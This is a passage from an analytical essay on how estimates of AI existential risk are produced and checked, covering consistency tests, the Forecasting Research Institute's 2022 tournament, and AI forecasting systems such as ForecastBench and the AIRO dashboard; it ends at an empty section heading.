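Most estimates of AI risk don't come with steps to check. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. They rated ten methods on four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and *uncertainty* is how well it measures doubt and corrects for bias. *Accessibility* is how easily a small research group can use it, and *utility* is how much it helps with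 policy and communication. These are their ratings for eight of the methods:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very low | High | Low |
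| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A *Bayesian network* resembles a fault tree but can represent causes that several failures share, such as the tsunami at Fukushima. Nobody had used one to estimate existential risk directly when Beard and colleagues wrote. Readers choosing between finished estimates can ignore the accessibility column, because how easy an estimate was to produce has no bearing on whether it is right.

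A method's rating is only a rough guide to any one estimate, because people can use the same method very differently. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on dangerous flu strains will start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. The engineer Martin Hellman openly chose his evidence on nuclear war to avoid seeming "alarmist".

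When a survey splits a question into parts, multiplying the median answers to the parts may not give the median answer to the whole. Suppose three experts estimate the chance of superintelligent AI at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 50% and 1%. Their overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 0.9%, so the median is 9%, but multiplying the two median answers, 50% and 50%, gives 25%.

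The risk researcher Seth Baum replied in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* that the easier methods in these ratings generally produce worse results, so better estimates will cost more. He also recommends splitting an estimate in two:

chance of existential catastrophe = chance of the initial event × chance that it is severe enough.

For nuclear war, the first factor depends on politics and weapons, while the second depends on how well survivors cope, and an expert on one may know little about the other. Baum adds that people can often make a decision without the probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed, but thought researchers could easily make their work both more rigorous and more accessible. Their original review includes examples of easy improvements, such as stating one's assumptions or taking a few hours of training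 in how to express uncertainty. Few of the people whose opinions they reviewed seem to have had such training.

### Checks on a set of estimates

Related estimates from the same forecaster can contradict each other, and anyone can check for that without knowing much about AI. For example, a larger disaster can't be more likely than a smaller one if every case of the larger also counts as a case of the smaller. The comparison with Hubinger's estimate relied on this rule.

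A forecaster who gives extinction by 2050 a 3% chance, but the death of more than a tenth of humanity by then only a 2% chance, would accept bets that together are sure to lose. They would consider 3 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out, and 2 cents fair for one that pays $1 if more than a tenth of humanity dies. A trader could sell them the first ticket, buy the second from them and keep a cent whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. This one works even though nobody can settle a bet after extinction, because the trader takes the profit at the start and the two $1 payments would cancel if humanity died out.

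The rule applies only if the definition of the smaller disaster includes the larger one. If the question about mass death counts only disasters that leave survivors, extinction could be more likely, and many pessimists about AI think it is. A definition that requires the deaths to happen within five years also excludes an extinction that takes a century.

An estimate for a later deadline also can't be lower than one for an earlier deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models pass this check, since their figure for 2050 is higher than the one for 2030.

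The last rule concerns conditional forecasts, which must average to the total. If somebody gives a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2040, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't, their total must be

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 1% = 4.6%.

A total of 12% would be impossible, however likely human-level AI is, because the total is an average and can't be higher than both of the numbers in it. Readers can apply the same check to the conditional forecasts from the institute's AI models.

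These rules need care when the numbers are group medians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk for experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-term questions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Checking that extinction is rated less likely than catastrophe works on medians, because if the same people answer both questions and each gives extinction the lower number, the median for extinction must also be lower.

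Adding up a group's median forecasts for each cause doesn't show whether its members' forecasts are consistent. The superforecasters' median chances of extinction were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered diseases, which add up to less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. That leaves a surprisingly large share for other causes, but each forecaster's own answers could still add up correctly.

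### How the question changes the answer

Consistency also means giving the same answer when a question is reworded. In a separate survey, the tournament team asked the public for the chance of human extinction in two formats. The median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds ("1 in how many"). These answers differ by a factor of 750,000, far more than any gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

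Besides changing the format, the team gave people who saw the odds version examples of very unlikely events to compare with. In the comments under the announcement, one reader suspected that odds make people think of lotteries and percentages make them think of ordinary uncertainties such as elections. Another thought the examples mattered more, and proposed a new survey with very unlikely examples in the percentage version and fairly likely ones in the odds version. Either explanation would mean that many members of the public had no stable probability in mind before being asked.

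A member of the tournament team, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts had already considered these risks and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If experts shifted by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, a 2% chance of extinction would become 1 in 50,000.

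The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways, one of which sets a deadline of a hundred years. According to its *FAQ*, all four versions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5%. This counts against the idea that the number came from the wording of one question. It doesn't show whether asking for odds instead of percentages would change researchers' answers as much as it changed the public's.

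Interviewers can also change an expert's answer by discussing it with them. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why not, then had them imagine what such a disease would be like. Afterwards only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. Perhaps Manheim got the others to consider a possibility they had dismissed too quickly. But imagining a disaster in detail can also make it seem more likely than it is, and we can't tell from the interviews how much each effect contributed.

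### Consistency tests of language models

Language models are easier to test for consistency than people, because a researcher can ask a model related questions in separate conversations, where it can't see its earlier answers. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten checks on forecasting questions. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed more than half the time when asked about an event and its opposite. It did better when one event implied another, as extinction implies mass death, but still failed 18% to 27% of the time.

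More recent models can do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether a model's conditional estimates average to its direct estimate. In one kind of problem, a model read reports from news sources along with each source's record of accuracy. In separate conversations, it estimated the chance that a claim was true, the chance that one of the sources was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if that source was careful and if it was not. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates differed from those implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Several other models had larger gaps, some of which remained when Potash reworded the questions.

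Potash used only problems with correct answers between 10% and 90%. Most estimates of extinction risk are below 10%, and a gap that looks trivial at 50% would matter a great deal at 1%. A model that answered 1% when asked directly and 2.5% when the question was split into parts would also be off by 1.5 points, but its second estimate would be two and a half times its first.

Even good models become less consistent when the prompt changes. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a share's return would fall in various ranges. They measured the models' inconsistency by calculating how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. This guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models. For the model they studied most closely, irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. Adding a headline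 about the company or instructions on how to make the forecast also raised it. A long briefing before a question about extinction may therefore make an AI model's answers less consistent.

Consistency is to some extent a sign of accuracy, which makes it more useful to check. The models in Andrews and Sarkar's test had nearly the same ranking for consistency as for Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Within each of Potash's seven models, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors. Part of this link is unavoidable, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. Paleka and colleagues found correlations with the Brier score as high as 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. But their check on questions and their opposites gave a correlation of −0.36 on one set of questions, meaning that the more consistent models were somewhat less accurate. They also accept that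 better models are better at both consistency and accuracy.

Consistency is weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill when the answers were adjusted to produce it. Paleka and colleagues built a program that adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably make its forecasts more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of repairing inconsistent forecasts from GPT-5.1. Asking a language model to reconcile the answers removed every inconsistency they measured but made the average Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which took account of the reasoning behind each forecast, left some inconsistencies but improved the score by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. In an experiment cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026),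 rewarding a model for correct forecasts reduced its contradictions.

Potash's results also bear on the argument about Carlsmith's steps. Where Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself most, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was better on average. So a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but neither the steps nor the overall impression is always more accurate.

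### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still know nothing. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model which answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts would be perfectly consistent with one another, but almost certainly all wrong.

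Checking the three rules cannot reveal that all of someone's estimates of disaster are a hundred times too high or too low. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction. If both numbers are divided by 100, extinction is still less likely. Dividing the estimates for every deadline by 100 leaves them in the same order. If the chances of catastrophe with and without human-level AI are divided by 100, the overall chance falls by the same factor and still equals their weighted average. The concerned experts' 20% and the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% differ by slightly more than a factor of 100, and both could belong to consistent sets of forecasts.

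## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to extinction risk

When a reader can't choose between two forecasters by checking their consistency, they might trust the one with the better record on resolved questions, as people do with weather forecasters. For extinction, this works only if forecasters who are better at predicting the next year or two also tend to be better at predicting a catastrophe decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the largest attempt so far to test this.

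Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, but its estimates of the benefits of science depend heavily on whether it uses the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar and the institute's summary of the AI forecasts swaps the two numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. The experts worked on several risks, and only about 30 specialized in AI.

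Everyone first made forecasts alone and explained them in writing. The organisers then formed separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and let them revise their forecasts. Next they merged the two kinds of team. Finally, each merged team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Everyone had to answer the long-term questions about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions.

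The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours of work a week over three or four months. Participants also voted on which teammates had written the most useful explanations, and the winners got cash prizes. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

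These were the final median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only 8 for 2100. For natural causes such as asteroids, both medians were about 0.004% by 2100, so the experts did not simply give higher numbers for everything. Still, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is in general.

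*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with one of the tournament's leaders. Karger said the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 started at 6% and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters' started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the superforecasters also moved down, away from the experts. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" and put little weight on the change, since news about AI safety during those months could have caused it.

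Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They think this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence carefully, but less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when they don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

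Extreme long-range forecasts only weakly support this explanation, because anyone who sincerely thinks the danger will come from much more capable systems would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. That belief is a less plausible explanation for misjudging the other participants.

The format may also have contributed to the failure to agree. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory, and that their team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had never seen a comment thread change anyone's mind on a subject this complex. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. So the failure to agree is not good evidence that the two sides' arguments were equally strong.

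### The questions that resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The total of 172 is much higher than the number of topics, probably because the institute counts each deadline separately.

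Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

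Individual participants did not beat either of two very simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The institute attributes the success of these rules to the fact that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. For the same reason, their success is not evidence that they can estimate extinction risk. A rule that assumes nothing will change gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it would score perfectly until extinction happened.

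Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
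| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The olympiad result favours the experts by 8.6/2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all four wrong. An expert who gave the gold medal an 8.6% chance was also badly surprised.

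The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about their own fields.

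### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also sorted participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't support the popular claims that the best forecasters think extinction is unlikely, or that the people who understood where AI was heading are the ones who fear it.

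The institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their beliefs about extinction risk. The result does not show that forecasting skill is useless for extinction, because testing that would require comparing short-term accuracy with accuracy on extinction, which nobody can observe. If the most accurate quarter of participants had all said 0.1%, that would support an estimate of 0.1% only for readers who already thought short-term skill carries over.

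The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and concern about AI, especially among specialists. With 169 people, a measured correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. With 30 AI experts, the margin is about 0.36.

Luck makes a real link harder to see. Suppose that only 30% of the variation in people's scores comes from lasting skill, which is plausible when they have answered at most a few dozen questions. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear in the data as

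0.3 × √0.3 ≈ 0.16,

which is barely outside the margin of error for the whole group.

The participants also varied little in skill. More than half were superforecasters, whom researchers had already selected for accuracy, which makes a link between accuracy and estimates of extinction risk harder to detect. Adding the public would widen the range. The public scored much worse, yet their median for extinction by AI was 2%, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. But their answers fell enormously when the institute asked for odds, so it is unclear which number to compare.

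A more basic problem is that the resolved questions didn't separate the worried participants from the unworried ones. In September 2024, before the scoring, Karger said he expected a "muddy picture" because the team had found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made much the same short-term forecasts. If two people give the same forecasts for 2024, they get the same score, whichever of them is right about 2100. Their scores therefore don't favor either view (the Bayes factor is 1), and we should expect a correlation near zero in either case.

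The results might also have been different with other participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. One commenter on the institute's announcement pointed to a few outstanding performers in another forecasting contest who gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny.

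Superforecasters' earlier records don't show that they can estimate extinction risk accurately. Those records come mostly from questions that resolved within about two years, and Karger says that most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probabilities lie between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2030 was one in a million. Someone who is excellent at telling 30% from 50% may still be unable to tell one in a million from one in a thousand.

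### Whether slow forecasts of AI should count against low estimates of risk

Others besides the tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders mostly expected it to be a little faster. Anyone who had assumed that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

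Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but the best score that September was 94%.

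Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and the article gives selected examples rather than scoring every forecast. Company leaders also tend to make predictions in interviews, where loose wording works in their favour. But superforecasters and experts came out in the same order in the tournament, where the organisers had fixed the questions in advance.

One conclusion is that we should trust low estimates of AI risk less. AI has to become very powerful before it can kill everyone, so people who thought such AI was far off had a reason to give low estimates. According to Hadshar, some of the tournament's teams argued that the steady gains from building larger models might not continue. If those teams relied on that argument and progress then beat their forecasts, they should raise their estimates of the risk.

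If AI advances faster than a forecaster expected, how far their estimate of extinction risk should rise depends on how much expecting slow progress had lowered it. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%. One gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving this century and a 3.8% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other gives it a 90% chance of arriving and a 0.42% chance of killing everyone if it does. If both become certain that it will arrive, the first person's estimate should rise tenfold, to 3.8%, while the second's should rise only to 0.42%.

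The superforecasters seem to have been closer to the second person. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, only 14 years later than the experts' 2046. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So even when these superforecasters assumed that AI would arrive, their median stayed below the experts' original 2%. The two questions were worded slightly differently, and the new one didn't specify that AI must be the cause.

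The Forecasting Research Institute measured the same effect more recently, in May and June 2026, when it asked its expert panel for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
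|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going by these medians, an expert who had expected slow progress and then became certain of rapid progress should raise their estimate for 2050 from 1% to 5%. That fivefold increase is large, but far too small to close a hundredfold gap between estimates. This is only a rough guide, because it treats medians as one person's forecasts.

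Even in the rapid scenario, the panel's estimate for 2050 is 5%. In 2022, the AI experts gave the same figure for the same catastrophe without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced faster than most people expected between the two estimates, so if they depended mainly on progress, we would expect the later one to be higher. The two groups contain different people, and who gets invited may affect the estimates more than four years of developments in AI.

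Someone could also accept that superforecasters were wrong about AI progress but deny that this tells us much about catastrophe. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely about what AI would be able to do than about what would happen as a result. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. An AI winning a gold medal in mathematics hardly affects the arguments made by teams that thought catastrophe unlikely. They argued that people would defend themselves, that regulators would keep AI away from critical systems, and that killing millions of people in remote places would take an AI a lot of effort for little benefit.

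Todd's comparison gives this view some support. Most forecasters underestimated AI technology itself but correctly expected that it would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Superforecasters do expect serious harm from AI. In the 2026 panel, their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

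Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about people who predicted AI progress well. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) correctly predicted that chatbots would write out their reasoning and then develop into agents, but its predictions of a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps mostly failed. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he worked on, is roughly on track technically, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and they still compete with one another.

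If catastrophe depends largely on how governments and companies respond to AI, then a good record of predicting benchmark results is a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk, whether high or low. But Nardo's argument rests on a handful of predictions by one forecaster and his colleagues, and political predictions are often harder to mark right or wrong than predictions of test scores.

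The forecasters themselves see some connection between the two subjects. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and the experts' estimates for 2050 are five times higher in the rapid scenario. A forecaster who has been badly surprised by AI since 2022 but hasn't changed a low estimate at all should be able to explain why. One good answer is that their expectation of survival never depended on the pace of progress, if their original reasoning bears that out.

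### What 2030 could add

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, so the result depends on how one person uses a disputed term. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will have done so, and experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1; if not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1 to 1.

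Other questions cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, US spending on computing research, and how much of US GDP comes from software. These may be more useful than further benchmarks, because they concern AI's effects on the world, on which the two groups disagreed more. Some questions can't favour either group because their forecasts were about the same. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

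If no catastrophe happens, the questions about catastrophe itself will add almost no evidence about which group forecasts more accurately. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003 to 1.

The more valuable result will be whether the people who were accurate about 2024 are still accurate about 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute can check. Eight years is much longer than the period over which superforecasters earned their reputation. If the accurate forecasters' skill has faded by 2030, there will be little reason to expect it to last until 2100. If it hasn't, the institute can check again whether the most accurate participants hold different views on extinction, this time with more questions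 and scores less affected by luck. It plans another comparison in 2050, 50 years before the longest extinction forecasts end.

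## When the forecaster is an AI

People comparing estimates of extinction risk can now get another one from an AI model. The best AI systems have records on short-term questions that rival those of superforecasters, but nobody knows whether the skill of either carries over to estimating extinction risk. AI models also raise problems of their own: their developers reward them for answers long before a distant event could happen, different models have learned from much the same text, and the companies that build them have an interest in what people believe about AI.

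### Records on questions that resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflict, while the "market" questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top-ranked of these systems, Cassi's, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

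The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The AI systems answered different questions two years later, and the institute used a statistical extrapolation to compare the two groups. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the AI systems. But the institute itself says the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

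Some AI systems may also be copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that when GPT-4.5 was given the current market price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. Dominus (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, matching the superforecasters may therefore mean little more than staying close to the market price.

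Metaculus compares a team of the best bots, as it calls automated forecasters, with a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
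| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests.

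A good AI system now deserves about as much trust as a skilled human forecaster on questions about the next few months. In the spring comparison, Metaculus asked about outcomes due between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

### How the Automated AI Risk Outlook works

The four-model forecast published the same week as Hubinger's warning comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score, and allows only one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

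The Forecasting Research Institute reruns the models every week for its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The institute publishes the individual forecasts and their unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the two middle forecasts.

The main questions ask for the chance that a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, from any cause and from AI in particular, with deadlines between six months away and 2100. Another asks about AI-enabled human disempowerment, which people could survive. These were the medians on 10 September 2026, beside those from the institute's human experts on similar questions:

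| Event | Forecaster | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| | Human experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | AI models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| | Human experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

If these medians were one forecaster's beliefs, the annual risk from AI would average about 0.14% from September 2027 to the end of 2030, 0.28% over the following twenty years and 0.13% in the second half of the century. A forecaster might well expect the danger to peak while people are still learning to control very capable AI. But a model could also produce this pattern by choosing a plausible number for each deadline without working out the annual risk between deadlines.

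The four models' forecasts on AI for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be much below 4.5%. Three of the forecasts are therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's is much lower. The median would be the same if Opus 5's forecast had been one in a million, so readers should look at the individual forecasts too.

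### Faster progress and smaller losses

The models also forecast how capable AI will be, then estimate the risk if progress is faster or slower than they forecast. In September, their median forecast for the top Epoch index score on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the median estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The human experts' estimates differed about twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, but their scenarios described AI in 2030 and were much further apart.

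Anyone can check the capability forecast by looking up the index next March. The forecast of the effect on risk is much harder to check, and AI models have been weak at this kind of conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the institute found models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the models had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

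Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. A high index score might go with higher risk because capable systems are dangerous, or because companies skimped on safety tests to reach that score. To study the difference between correlation and causation, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. The institute's white paper on AIRO includes preliminary forecasts conditional on policies. A government that mistook correlation for causation in such forecasts could choose the wrong policy.

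AIRO also covers losses small enough that many people would survive to measure them. The models estimate the chance that total harm from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and AI misalignment, will reach each of several levels. Harm can reach a level through deaths or through equivalent illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. If losses that the models gave a 5% chance happened 20% of the time, we would have good reason to suspect that their estimates for larger losses were also too low.

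The smaller losses test only part of the estimate. Suppose two models both give a 20% chance of a loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths by 2030. One puts the chance that such a loss grows to kill a tenth of humanity at 1 in 40, and the other puts it at 1 in 4,000. Their estimates for this route to catastrophe are therefore 0.5% and 0.005%, but because both gave the smaller loss the same probability, its occurrence wouldn't favour either. To compare the models, graders would need enough losses of different sizes to see how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, and they would still have to extrapolate a long way.

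Converting financial losses into deaths makes the comparison harder. At $2.2 million per death, a cyberattack that cost $220 billion and killed nobody would count the same as 100,000 deaths. An accurate forecast of that attack would be little evidence that a model can predict mass death.

### What short questions teach a forecaster

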